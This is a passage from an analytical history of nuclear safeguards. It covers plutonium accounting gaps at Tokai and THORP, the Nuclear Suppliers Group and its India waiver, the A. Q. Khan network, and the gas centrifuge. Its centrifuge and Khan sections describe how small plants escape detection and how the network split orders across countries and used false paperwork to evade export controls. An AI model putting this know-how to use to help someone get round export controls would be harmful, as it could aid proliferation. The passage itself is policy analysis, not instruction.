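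Scrap at the same site caused a similar problem. According to press reports in the mid-1990s, it contained 100 to 150 kg of plutonium. Much of the scrap was impure, and instruments could measure its plutonium only to within 10 to 50%. Even at 10%, the smallest detectable loss from 150 kg is about six SQ. It took until 1998 for Japan and the IAEA to agree on a five-year programme to make the scrap uniform enough to measure.

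The French plant at Cadarache had a similar problem. In 2002 Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, reported an unacceptable amount of missing plutonium there, and it did not accept the operator's explanation until 2004.

### Tokai's reprocessing plant: 206 kg, then 59 kg

In January 2003 the Japanese government said that the Tokai reprocessing plant had produced 206 kg less plutonium since 1977 than expected. The shortfall was over 25 SQ, and almost 3% of the expected amount. It was a shipper-receiver difference, the gap between what the reactor owners had estimated was in their fuel and what the plant measured, rather than MUF in the strict sense.

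Three months later the government revised the figure to 59 kg, as The Japan Times reported. The science ministry blamed a computational error and the difficulty of estimating how much plutonium a reactor makes. It accounted for the rest as follows:

| Explanation | Plutonium |
|---|---|
| In high-level liquid waste | 106 kg |
| Lost to radioactive decay in storage | 29 kg |
| Probably stuck in discarded fuel tubes | 12 kg |
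| Still unexplained | 59 kg |
| Total | 206 kg |

The ministry said there was no fear that anyone had taken plutonium out of the plant, and that the IAEA had endorsed its findings. Lyman doubts that anyone could know the first three figures so exactly, because plutonium in hulls and liquid waste is hard to measure.

No evidence has emerged that anyone diverted plutonium from Tokai, and an innocent explanation is much more likely. The remaining 59 kg is about 0.8% of the plutonium that went through the plant in a quarter of a century, so measurement error could account for it, but it is also more than seven SQ. Accountancy cannot distinguish measurement error from diversion here, so confidence that Japan has not made a bomb has to come from other sources.

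### THORP: a leak that went unnoticed for months

An accident at Britain's Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP), at Sellafield in Cumbria, tested whether accountancy would reveal a large loss. A pipe feeding one of the plant's accountancy tanks broke, and dissolved fuel ran onto the floor of a sealed, steel-lined cell. The leak had begun by August 2004, and the operator found it with a camera on 20 April 2005.

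Early accounts of the leak differ from the official ones. Lyman, writing a few months later, gave 19 tonnes of uranium and 190 kg of plutonium. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that 83,000 litres of liquid had leaked, containing 22 tonnes of uranium and about 160 kg of plutonium, according to World Nuclear News' *Thorp report calls for sustained excellence*. *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*, Engineering X's case study of the accident, gives the same figures. By the official figure, about 20 SQ of plutonium lay on the floor for months.

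The warnings started early. The US Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005), which summarises the operator's own inquiry, gives the sequence:

- In July and August 2004 the shipper-receiver difference went slightly outside its normal range. Safeguards staff were not concerned.
- In November 2004 and February 2005, samples from the bottom of the cell contained uranium. Investigators found no sign that anyone had acted on them.
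- Around 15 January 2005 the pipe probably broke completely.
- In March 2005 the balance showed a large discrepancy. Staff put it down to an error in a complex calculation.
- In April 2005 a second calculation confirmed the loss, and managers ordered the camera inspection.

Over the same months, the cell's level gauge, which had a history of false readings, gave more than 100 alarms that staff considered spurious, and they investigated two of them. They believed that a modern plant with welded pipes could not leak on this scale, so they took any sign of a leak to be a paperwork error. The plant's safety case had assumed that staff would find a leak within a few days, according to Human Factors 101's *THORP (Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant)*. A court later fined the operator £500,000.

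Accountancy partly succeeded here, because the safeguards department prompted the search after the alarms and samples had failed to. But nobody was convinced until many SQ had been lost, even though no one was trying to hide the loss. The 160 kg is also less than a yearly balance at Rokkasho could reliably detect. People misjudged the earliest warning, and better instruments would not have corrected that. People who see many false alarms stop believing new ones, which is a practical reason for the IAEA to keep its own false-alarm rate low.

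The leak also damaged confidence in near-real-time accountancy, in which the operator keeps a running estimate of the material in each piece of equipment instead of waiting for the yearly clean-out. In 2001 the operator and Euratom had called this system "fully operational" at THORP. After the leak, the operator reported in its review that the plant's accountancy was not designed to track material in anything like real time. Lyman concluded that the earlier claim had been a bluff. Euratom's inspectors also had access to the operator's data, but Lyman found no indication that they noticed the leak any sooner.

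### Seals, cameras and resident inspectors

The IAEA's reply to its critics is that it has never relied on the balance alone. It treats accountancy as fundamental and adds what it calls containment and surveillance:

- Seals show whether anyone has opened a container or a door. Simple ones work once and have unique markings. Electronic ones log every opening and can report to inspectors remotely.
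- Cameras record what happens while inspectors are away.
- Radiation detectors watch the openings through which plutonium could leave.
- At plants that handle large amounts of plutonium, the standard safeguards agreement allows for inspection so frequent that it is in practice continuous.
- Inspectors can arrive at short notice on random dates. At fuel fabrication plants, the operator files its data almost as it goes along, so inspectors can compare the latest entries with what they find.

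Near-real-time accountancy belongs here as well. If it works, it gives many of the benefits of frequent inventories without stopping the plant.

There is a good argument for this combination. A loss of 8 kg can't be distinguished from measurement error on seven tonnes, but the plutonium still has to leave the building, and a detector at a doorway measures only what passes through it, however much the plant processes. Seals also help, by turning bulk material back into items. Once the operator has put plutonium powder in a can, and inspectors have measured and sealed it, they can check the seal instead of measuring the powder again. Some specialists thought these measures were enough. In the year of Miller's paper, a newsletter of the American Physical Society (1990) published J. E. Lovett's article "International Safeguards for Reprocessing Can be Effective".

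The weak point of seals and cameras is resolving alarms, since a broken seal or a gap in the video does not prove that material is missing. According to the IAEA's glossary, the final way to settle the question is to measure the material. That is straightforward for a sealed can, but with a tank of solution in the middle of the process, inspectors may face the same measurement errors that the cameras were meant to compensate for.

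Lyman also objects to the reliance on cooperation at Rokkasho. Members of the team that designed the safeguards there said open cooperation between the IAEA, Japan and the operator was the most important factor in their success. To save money, the agency also shares an on-site analytical laboratory with the operator, which creates an opportunity for tampering that the agency must guard against. Lyman had seen no report claiming that the Rokkasho system could meet the detection goals.

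The safeguards system at Rokkasho is probably good enough for a country that wants to prove its honesty, and the risk of getting caught may deter a government that is merely tempted to divert plutonium. There is very little evidence about how the system would perform against a determined government that controlled the site, because no such government has put a plant of this size under safeguards.

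### Is 8 kg the right goal?

All these comparisons use the IAEA's significant quantity, which some critics think is too high. The agency's advisory group proposed the values in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements. Cochran notes that the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, had proposed cutting the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight. Moore wrote in December 2025 that if a state can divert enough material for a weapon without reaching the significant quantity, there is arguably a "hole" in the system, which governments should acknowledge and keep under review.

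The critics are probably right about the physics, but a lower SQ would make little difference to the balance at a plant like Rokkasho. The detectable loss would still be 246 kg, which is about 60 SQ at the U.S. Department of Energy's value of 4 kg, or about 250 at the value Cochran cites. More inspections would not remove a systematic error from a tank measurement. A lower SQ would matter more at small plants and stores, where inspectors can come close to meeting the present goal. They would have to take larger samples and visit more often.

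Cochran also objects to the timing. The one-month goal for separated plutonium is longer than the conversion time but too short for diplomacy. The agency's staff could hardly write their report in a month, let alone take it through the Board of Governors to the Security Council. Even perfect counting would therefore give little warning once a state has a stock of separated plutonium.

### Rokkasho in 2026

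Miller's calculation is still hypothetical, because Rokkasho has not opened. The plant was in start-up testing when Lyman wrote in 2005, and its operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel, has repeatedly postponed its completion since. On 8 June 2026 the company finished explaining its design and construction plans to the nuclear regulator, more than six months later than planned, according to Saitama Shimbun's *再処理審査で原燃説明終了* (2026). It expected to need another three or four months to prepare a corrected application, and the review had no scheduled end date. In September, nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026) still described Japan's reprocessing policy as lacking a clear path forward.

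Even so, pressure to open the plant is growing, because Japan is restarting reactors and running out of room for their spent fuel. Yamaguchi (2026), in *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws*, reports that the cooling pools at three power stations will be full within five years. One is Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear power station. Its general manager warned that generation would stall "sooner or later" without a solid plan for the fuel.

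## India's 1974 test and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

Inspectors can work at Japan's plutonium plants because Japan agreed to let them in. India had not agreed to inspections of the reactor that produced the plutonium for its first nuclear explosion, on 18 May 1974. Canada had supplied the reactor and the United States had supplied its heavy water, both for peaceful use. Only a handful of countries sold nuclear equipment and materials at the time. After the test, they tried to agree on common conditions of sale and keep to them, so that a country that could not make its own equipment would have to accept those conditions or go without.

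### A reactor without inspectors

Canada agreed to supply the reactor, called CIRUS, in 1954, a year after President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech opened the way to trade in nuclear technology. The reactor came without safeguards, partly because the IAEA did not exist yet, according to *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), a history of the suppliers' talks based on British archives. CIRUS used heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen than ordinary water does. Heavy water slows neutrons while absorbing very few, so the reactor could run on natural uranium and India needed no enrichment plant. India irradiated uranium in CIRUS, separated the plutonium and used it in the 1974 device.

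India maintained that it had tested a "peaceful nuclear device", not a bomb. According to *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?* (Hibbs, 2024), Canada's agreement may have permitted this, but the American agreement on the heavy water expressly ruled it out. In 1970, the State Department had told its embassy in India that developing a peaceful nuclear explosive would be "tantamount to development of nuclear weapons". The United States had therefore anticipated the dispute four years before the test, but it had little to rely on except the wording of India's promise.

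India got what it needed from only two governments, both friendly, and they could have insisted on stricter terms. The Nonproliferation Treaty did not make up for the lack of stricter terms. India had not joined, and neither had France, one of the main exporters. Even for members, the treaty left it unclear which equipment they could sell only under safeguards.

### The trigger list

Fifteen states had been meeting in Vienna since 1971 to settle that last point. Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor, chaired the meetings, and the group became known as the Zangger Committee. The treaty's export rule covers equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making or using fissile material, but the treaty does not define the phrase, so a company with an order for pumps could not tell whether its pumps counted. The committee drew up a list of the materials and equipment covered by the rule, called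 the trigger list because exporting anything on it triggers a requirement for IAEA safeguards. The list includes uranium, thorium and plutonium, as well as reactors and plants that enrich uranium, reprocess spent fuel, make reactor fuel or produce heavy water.

The committee also set three conditions for selling these items to a state that has no recognised nuclear weapons and is outside the treaty. Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why was the NSG created?* summarises them:

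- The buyer promises not to use the items, or material made with them, in nuclear explosives.
- The IAEA applies safeguards to them.
- If the buyer sells the items on, it requires the same conditions of the next buyer.

Under these rules, inspectors would have had access to CIRUS, but only to the reactor and the material that passed through it. India could have built another reactor beside it and kept inspectors out of that one. The rules also have no status in international law, and each government applies them through its own export laws, according to the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026), a collection of the main documents.

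The IAEA published the trigger list on 3 September 1974, less than four months after India's test. The committee has had to revise it many times as technology has changed, adding detail on gas centrifuges in 1984 and on several other enrichment methods in 1994. The latest revision, in November 2025, clarified that heavy water needs controls only if it is for use in a reactor.

American officials did not think the Zangger Committee was enough. Stewart quotes one of them, Charles Van Doren, telling the British that the committee's link to the treaty made it unacceptable to France. If France sold without the committee's conditions, buyers who disliked them could buy from France, and the other exporters would lose business without stopping the sales.

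### Seven governments in London

About ten weeks after the test, US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger discussed forming a new group with his planning staff. The United States invited Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany, and the seven countries began meeting in London in 1975, at first in secret. Their group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG).

France joined because the new group was informal and had no tie to the treaty, which France regarded as discriminatory. It also had a commercial motive, and French officials told the British that they wanted common rules so that no supplier could win contracts by asking for weaker safeguards. France would not accept a permanent institution, and it wanted the same rules for buyers inside and outside the treaty.

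The Soviet Union began giving China nuclear assistance in 1955, but grew alarmed at Mao Zedong's interest in nuclear weapons and ended its cooperation in 1961. China tested a bomb three years later. Hibbs (2017) argues in *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* that this experience made Moscow sympathetic to the Canadian and American complaint about India. By then the Soviet Union also cared more about new nuclear powers near its borders than about its ideological quarrel with American nuclear trade.

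The seven soon invited eight more countries, all European, and in February 1978 the IAEA published guidelines that all fifteen had accepted. A buyer's government had to promise not to use the goods for any nuclear explosion, which closed the loophole for "peaceful" nuclear devices. The government also had to protect the material against theft and get the supplier's consent before passing on sensitive items. A buyer of an enrichment plant could not use it to enrich uranium above 20% U-235 without permission. Suppliers were also to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants.

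### What France would not accept

The guidelines still allowed a country to run an unsafeguarded reactor beside a safeguarded one. Canada, Britain and the United States wanted to sell listed items only to countries with full-scope safeguards, which cover all of a country's nuclear material. France refused. Before the group's third meeting, in September 1975, British officials thought that four of the seven governments supported the idea and that two more would agree if France did.

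Britain looked for a compromise. Under one scheme, any plant that safeguarded material passed through would itself come under safeguards, so inspection would gradually spread through a country's nuclear industry. The Americans doubted that France would like this much better than the strict rule. The other six governments were more or less willing to adopt the strict rule, but it would have been of little use without France.

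The group held no full meetings between September 1977 and March 1991. France feared that developing countries would see further meetings as suppliers ganging up on them. President Carter, who took office in 1977, cared most about stopping reprocessing and set up a separate international study of the nuclear fuel cycle. Joseph Nye, the official in charge of the policy, later told Stewart that the study had put off the safeguards dispute.

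Stewart thinks the gap did damage. Some of the goods most useful to a weapons programme are dual-use, meaning that ordinary industry uses them too, and the trigger list did not cover them. Britain knew as early as 1976 that Pakistan might be buying such goods for enrichment, but without meetings where it could raise the matter, it had to approach other governments one by one. Regular meetings would probably have helped, as Stewart argues, though they would not have guaranteed a dual-use list. The members had hardly discussed one in the 1970s, and they made money selling many of the goods.

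By 1992, inspectors had found that Iraq, a treaty member, had been using dual-use imports in a secret weapons programme, and France had decided to join the treaty. At a meeting in Warsaw that spring, the group adopted both missing rules. It made full-scope safeguards a condition for new exports of trigger-list items to any state that the treaty does not recognise as a nuclear-weapon state. It also agreed on a second list, of dual-use goods, which had 67 categories according to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. The condition for these goods is weaker. A nuclear plant that receives them needs IAEA safeguards, but the rest of the country does not.

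The suppliers had taken seventeen years to agree on full-scope safeguards. The others never found a way to make France accept the rule, and agreement came when France changed its view of the treaty.

### How an export request is decided

Suppose a German company receives an order for a precision machine tool from an engineering firm abroad, in a country without nuclear weapons. Machine tools are on the dual-use list because they can make parts for a weapons programme as well as for cars. The order would go through roughly these steps:

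1. The company compares the tool with the technical specification on the list. If the tool meets it, the company needs a licence. If the tool falls just short, the government can still require one under a "catch-all" rule of 2004, when it suspects that the buyer is working for a weapons programme.
2. The company applies to the German authorities. The NSG has no licensing office and its members do not vote on individual sales.
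3. Officials look into who will use the tool and for what, and whether the buyer's country has effective export controls of its own. They must be satisfied that the tool will not go to a nuclear plant without safeguards or to work on explosives.
4. They check whether another member has already refused a similar sale. If one has, they must consult that government before they approve theirs.
5. If they are satisfied, they issue the licence. If they are not, they refuse it and send the other members a denial notice, which tells them about the refusal.

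The denial notice addresses the problem that had worried France. When a government refuses a sale, one of its own companies loses money, and the buyer still gets the tool if a foreign competitor takes the order. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*, members are expected not to make sales identical or similar to those that another member has denied. Early notices travelled slowly, so the members moved to a computer system, which the United States now runs.

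An order for a reactor would face more conditions. The buyer's government, not just the company, would have to give formal assurances about explosives, theft and resale, and accept IAEA safeguards on the country's whole nuclear industry. Even then, under a principle the group adopted in 1994, the exporting government should refuse unless it is satisfied that the sale would not help to spread nuclear weapons. Iraq had shown that membership of the treaty was not enough by itself.

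The procedure depends on honest national officials. If a government wants the sale to go ahead, these five steps cannot stop it. The government can consult the country that issued a denial notice and then approve the sale anyway. NTI points out that the group is a voluntary association with no formal way to enforce its rules.

### Why rivals cooperated

The seven founders included nearly all the countries with the industry to build nuclear weapons from scratch, according to Hibbs. The group grew from 15 members in 1978 to 34 in 2001 and 48 in 2026, but its membership overstates the number of suppliers. The group's policy is to admit every member of the European Union, and an official from one reactor-exporting country told Hibbs that a few of these were "not real nuclear suppliers". Most members import much of what their nuclear industries use. Only a few countries can sell a complete reactor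 or an enrichment plant, much as in 1975.

Unlike the items on the trigger list, which few countries supply, dual-use goods often have many suppliers. In 1978, British officials listed more than 20 countries that made, or might be able to make, a type of electrical inverter that Pakistan wanted. Controls on dual-use goods can therefore delay a buyer and raise its costs, but the buyer will often be able to find another supplier.

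The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to control nuclear exports through the last fifteen years of the Cold War. Neither wanted more nuclear powers, and each worried about its own allies and clients as well as the other's. Moscow watched East Germany, Cuba and North Korea, while Washington watched West Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. They shared intelligence about South Africa's weapons programme. When they learned that a West German trader was sending Soviet heavy water to India and Pakistan under false declarations, both pursued the case. The Soviet government also cracked down on officials in Ukraine who had been exporting heavy water in shipments just under the 1,000 kg threshold for controls.

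An American participant told Hibbs of an understanding with the Soviets "that we would keep our politics out of the NSG". This seems broadly right, but politics did sometimes intrude. In 1977 Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, advised against enlarging the group because that would let the Soviet Union see how Western suppliers dealt with their customers. A year later British officials were wary of asking Moscow to help block sales to Pakistan, because Moscow might use the request to build closer ties with Pakistan. The group's members also had few occasions to quarrel, since it did not meet for most of this period.

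Restraint also cost suppliers fairly little, because the nuclear market was hardly growing. The United States started no new reactor projects between the late 1970s and 2013, European construction slowed in the 1980s, and the Chernobyl accident of 1986 set back Soviet plans for a decade. Around 2000, many suppliers began to expect a nuclear revival, with India as one of its largest customers, and their restraint weakened.

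### Exceptions for India and Pakistan

Russia was the first to test the 1992 rule. It planned to sell power reactors to India, which had refused full-scope safeguards, and said that a 1988 agreement exempted the sale. The United States asked for proof that the agreement had included a contract for these reactors, but Russia gave none and went ahead. In 2001 Russia sent fuel for two American-built reactors at Tarapur, near Mumbai, citing an exception for supplies essential to safety. The Arms Control Association reports that 32 of the 34 members had declared that the shipment would contradict Russia's commitments. Russia suspended the supply in 2004 and resumed it in 2006, when few members objected.

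By then the United States was negotiating its own nuclear agreement with India. President George W. Bush's administration saw India as a counterweight to China, and American companies hoped to sell it reactors. India would not join the treaty because it would have to give up its weapons first, so the agreement needed an exception to the full-scope rule. The United States first considered setting criteria for India to meet, which other countries could also have tried to meet. In the end the United States, France and Russia, all of which wanted to sell to India, insisted on an exception for India alone.

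Several members had reservations, and the United States put pressure on them. In September 2008 the group agreed by consensus to let members sell listed goods to India for peaceful use in civil plants under IAEA safeguards. In return, India separated its civil plants from its military ones, placed the civil ones under safeguards, agreed to sign an Additional Protocol, promised to follow the group's guidelines and continued its moratorium on nuclear tests.

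Supporters of the waiver argue that India already had nuclear weapons, so refusing to trade with it prevented little, and that the rules work better if every large nuclear country follows them. These arguments have some merit, but safeguards on India's civil reactors do not limit what it does in its military ones, and importing fuel for the civil reactors leaves more of India's own uranium for military use. The waiver also weakened the incentive to accept full-scope safeguards, which the group had made a condition of nuclear trade in 1992. Hibbs (2011), in *The Future of the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, describes a workshop where 75 experts, including officials from 30 member governments, could not agree whether India was a single exception or the start of a new policy.

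The commercial gains have so far been small. India planned 12 reactors with American and French companies, but none had materialised by late 2024. Officials in the supplier countries mainly blamed India's liability rules.

China sold reactors to Pakistan, which is also outside the treaty. When China joined the NSG in 2004, it told members that it would keep supplying fuel for two reactors it had already sold to Pakistan, at Chashma, and mentioned no further sales. In 2010 it announced two more reactors, which it said were "grandfathered" by an agreement older than its membership. It offered no more evidence for this than Russia had. The United States objected, but China kept selling and later began building reactors at Karachi. Some participants in the 2011 workshop thought the trade was too small to justify negotiating criteria for a Pakistani exception.

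These sales hurt the group's authority more than they hurt nonproliferation. Unlike CIRUS, the reactors that Russia and China sold were under safeguards specific to each sale. Hibbs found that officials were still broadly confident that no member would knowingly sell trigger-list items to a country trying to build the bomb. The suppliers have largely agreed on which countries to keep from getting nuclear weapons, but much less on what to do about friendly countries that already have them.

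### The group in 2025 and 2026

India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan all have nuclear programmes and remain outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group. India and Pakistan applied to join in 2016, but both applications have stalled. Every existing member must agree to admit a new one. China publicly insisted that India first join the Nonproliferation Treaty, and it favoured common criteria that could also admit Pakistan. If India joined first, it could block Pakistan permanently. Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat who now heads the IAEA, persuaded India to promise in principle not to, but the compromise failed.

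China may not be the only obstacle. Hibbs reported in 2024 that several important suppliers in Europe, North America and Asia did not want to admit either country yet, even though some officially supported India. China's open opposition spares them from having to say so. The group has not decided on any membership application since 2018, and Jordan and Namibia are also waiting.

The group's technical work continues. At their 2025 meeting in Cape Town, where they marked the group's fiftieth anniversary, members changed the specification for turboexpanders, machines that cool gases. In a presentation at the treaty's review conference in May 2026, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) told delegates that the IAEA had published this and the other changes of the previous three years on 21 April. In *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi*, Tropepi (2026) told the same conference that a five-year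 review of the rules on enrichment technology had ended in 2024 with no change. The group has no secretariat or general budget. It changes its rules only by consensus, which makes new rules hard to adopt but also makes existing ones hard to weaken.

### Is it a cartel?

Developing countries have long called the group a cartel that rich states use to deny technology to poorer ones. India said the same for three decades before it sought to join. Indonesia raised the complaint again at the 2026 review conference, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, which consists mostly of developing countries. According to United Nations' *(Main Committee II) Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (2026), an automatic transcript, Indonesia argued that any restriction on sales to treaty members with comprehensive safeguards goes against the treaty. Those states have accepted their side of the 1968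 bargain and expect the technology in return.

The suppliers reply in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026) that the group has no mechanism for limiting supply and that each government makes its own licensing decisions. They say that few treaty members have been refused, and that almost all refusals have concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. They add that common rules make it easier for them to sell, because they can show that a sale is safe.

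The group is not a cartel in the economic sense, because it does not fix prices or quantities. The claim about refusals is plausible, but outsiders cannot easily check it because the group's discussions are confidential. The claim also leaves out sales that companies never proposed because they expected a refusal. Denial notices exist so that a buyer refused by one supplier will be refused by the others, which is the kind of joint action the critics mean.

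Critics of the guidelines have their strongest case on enrichment and reprocessing. Under the guidelines, suppliers should be especially cautious about selling these plants, even to a treaty member that has kept all its promises. Countries that had no say in the rule therefore lose access to something the treaty permits. The justification is that such plants leave little warning time if a country decides to build a weapon, and a country that complies today may not do so for the next thirty years. This is a sound reason for caution, but countries that already have the plants can accept it more easily.

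The waiver is harder for the suppliers to defend. At the same meeting, Libya, speaking for the Arab Group, expressed concern about any further attempt to exempt a country outside the treaty from the group's rules. The suppliers can cite the commitments India made in 2008, but a treaty member without nuclear weapons must put all its nuclear material under safeguards to buy the same reactor.

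## Pakistan, the Khan network and the gas centrifuge

Pakistan began its enrichment programme while the suppliers in London were still negotiating their rules. It did not need them to sell it an enrichment plant, because it bought the parts and assembled the plant itself. This was possible because the gas centrifuge made enrichment a far smaller undertaking than it had been at Oak Ridge. Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist who brought centrifuge designs home from the Netherlands, later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A uranium bomb still needed HEU, but the equipment for making HEU had become much harder to control.

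### Sixteen days at Almelo

Khan worked for a Dutch contractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German consortium that enriches uranium for power stations. According to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008), India's 1974 nuclear test prompted Khan to help Pakistan by copying blueprints. Urenco's Dutch partner at Almelo had asked him to translate advanced German designs into Dutch, which gave him 16 days of unsupervised access (Carnegie Endowment chronology, 2005).

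In August 1975 Pakistan began buying components from Urenco's European suppliers. A physicist at its embassy in Belgium approached a Dutch company for inverters, which control centrifuge motors. Many other parts came from Dutch firms that Khan knew. Much of this was dual-use equipment, which the trigger list did not cover.

American intelligence officials wanted to keep monitoring Khan, and twice persuaded the Dutch authorities not to arrest him. Waiting turned out badly. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), estimates in a chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014) that by around 1983 Pakistan could make enough HEU for about one bomb every two years.

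Kemp doubts that the theft helped Pakistan much. The drawings were for an advanced machine that was hard to make, and they lacked important manufacturing details. The centrifuge Pakistan ended up with performed worse than the simple ones other countries had developed alone, so Kemp thinks Khan's designs probably slowed the programme down. This is hard to prove, since nobody knows how Pakistan would have done without them. Khan also brought information about suppliers, which must have saved some time.

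### A plant that fits in a cafeteria

A gas centrifuge is a hollow cylinder that spins uranium gas at very high speed, so the heavier U-238 tends to collect near the wall. One machine handles very little gas and separates it only slightly, so a plant connects many in groups called cascades. The older method, gaseous diffusion, repeatedly pushed the gas through porous barriers, using hundreds or thousands of large compressors.

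Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, quotes Kemp's comparison of diffusion and centrifuge plants. The diffusion plant at Oak Ridge employed some 12,000 people at its wartime peak, covered 44 acres under one roof, and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. A centrifuge plant able to enrich uranium for one bomb a year would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. In 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million. The Americans built Oak Ridge for a much larger output, so the comparison isn't quite like for like. But diffusion also uses far more power for the same floor space. Wood and colleagues give about 160 watts per square metre for a typical centrifuge plant, similar to a restaurant, and 10,000 for a diffusion plant.

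A centrifuge plant uses so little power that satellites cannot pick out its heat, and from outside it can look like any other industrial building. It also leaks very little gas, so inspectors cannot detect it from more than a few kilometres away and need to know roughly where to look.

Centrifuge plants proved hard to detect during the Cold War. The Soviet Union opened its first in 1957, and the United States did not learn of it until the Russians disclosed it 34 years later. After China's first nuclear test in 1964, American intelligence was confident that China had no centrifuge technology, although Chinese engineers were already working on their second generation of machines. An intense intelligence effort missed Soviet plants for three decades, so a small plant in a country that nobody is watching should be even harder to detect.

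In 1960 John McCone, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, warned that with a centrifuge plant "there would be no effects of the operation which would easily disclose the plant". The United States persuaded every Western research programme to classify its work, but it had already published reports by an Austrian engineer on the Soviet design, which he had worked on as a prisoner of war. Within a decade nine countries had successful centrifuge programmes.

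Centrifuges are also the cheapest way to make reactor fuel, so governments cannot simply ban them. Wood and colleagues calculate that a plant big enough to fuel one commercial reactor could instead make HEU for dozens of weapons a year. The central question about Iran became how quickly it could switch from making fuel to making HEU for weapons.

### From buyer to seller

Once Pakistan had its own plant, Khan began to sell old centrifuge parts and blueprints. Iranian officials paid around $3 million for a set of designs in a Dubai hotel room in 1987, according to openDemocracy. Iran then tried to buy the parts and build centrifuges itself, but struggled. In 1993 it returned to the network for machines and components, which became the basis of its programme at Natanz. Khan also made a deal with North Korea. Iraq turned him down because it feared a sting operation.

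The network spread its manufacturing across several countries. Dawn's *Khan network supplied n parts made in Europe, Southeast Asia* reports that investigators identified about half a dozen key workshops, each suited to particular components. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, described parts designed in one country, made in a second, shipped through a third and assembled in a fourth, for use in a fifth. Each country's export authority would therefore have seen only a small part of the order.

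The network was good at finding places with weak export laws, such as Dubai, Malaysia and South Africa, according to the Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology*. Goods that the NSG monitored went there under false paperwork and then on to the real buyer. Weak laws cannot be the whole explanation, because the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) lists Germany and Japan, two of the NSG's founders, among 13 countries whose companies or workshops supplied Libya.

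### What Libya got for its money

Libya is the best-documented of Khan's customers because it renounced its programme in December 2003 and gave inspectors more access than its agreements required. It had plenty of uranium after importing 2,263 tonnes of concentrate from Niger between 1978 and 1981, but no way to enrich it. In 1973 it had tried to buy 20 calutrons, which enrich uranium with magnets, from the French company Thomson-CSF. NTI's *Libya Nuclear Overview* records that the French government blocked the sale, although the company's top officials apparently supported it.

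The IAEA pieced together what followed, largely from Libya's own account:

| Date | Libya's progress with centrifuges |
|---|---|
| Early 1980s to 1992 | A foreign expert helps Libyan technicians, who never produce a working machine |
| 1984 | Khan offers the technology, and Libya decides that it is too demanding |
| 1989–1991 | Libya buys information from Khan and feels that it has overpaid |
| 1997 | The network delivers 20 assembled centrifuges of an older type and parts for 200 more |
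| October 2000 | Libya completes its first successful test of a single centrifuge |
| Late 2000 to April 2002 | Libya starts cascades of 9, 19 and 64 machines and finishes none |
| From December 2002 | Parts for an order of 10,000 newer machines arrive in bulk, but none of the rotating parts |

RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* estimates that the network had to buy or make about a million parts for its last order, and took over a factory in Malaysia to make many of them. Police in South Africa found a system designed to run 1,000 centrifuges. According to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*, the system could have produced enough weapons-grade uranium for several bombs a year once the Libyans had assembled it.

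They probably could not have. Eighteen years after Khan's first offer, Libya had not finished a cascade of nine centrifuges. It had never enriched any uranium, and it had only partly assembled a uranium-processing plant it had bought in 1986. The network had also sent weapon design documents, but the IAEA concluded that Libya could neither design nor make the components and found no sign that it had tried.

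Much of the network's sensitive information, including some on weapon design, was in electronic form, which the IAEA called a matter of serious concern. Governments shipped most of Libya's equipment, including centrifuges, to the United States, but they couldn't tell how many copies of the files remained elsewhere.

### The BBC China

In October 2003 American and Italian authorities removed centrifuge parts from the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship bound for Libya, at the port of Taranto. The parts came from the Malaysian factory and had passed through Dubai. The CIA had penetrated the company that made them. The shipment was the factory's fourth, so the first three had presumably got through.

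Another shipment of centrifuge components got past the authorities and reached Libya in March 2004, several months after it renounced the programme, according to a Reuters account of a 2004 IAEA report, carried by Business Recorder. Libya itself disclosed the delivery.

The Los Angeles Times credits the interception with spurring Muammar Gaddafi to give up the programme. Kemp puts more weight on what Libya received, chiefly relief from sanctions and better relations with the West. Both probably mattered, and Libya was giving up very little. Libyan officials interviewed for the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb* disagreed sharply about how far the programme had got, and some said there had not been much of a programme.

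American intelligence had missed Libya's programme for about 16 years. Its eventual knowledge came disproportionately from Libya's purchases, and it learned little or nothing about the work inside the country. Khan's customers therefore gave up some secrecy by buying from him, because intelligence agencies were watching him.

### Could most countries build centrifuges alone?

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that governments cannot contain the centrifuge by closing black markets, although the Libyan case suggests that they can. He argues that nearly every state could now build simple centrifuges without foreign help and without materials that exporters can control. If so, export rules would stop only the states that choose to buy abroad.

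Kemp's chapter in Sokolski's book sets out the historical evidence. It counts 20 countries that have acquired centrifuges, of which 17 started with small, simple machines that export rules do not effectively restrict. Fourteen of them brought these machines to a level suitable for making weapons material without foreign assistance. The programmes were small:

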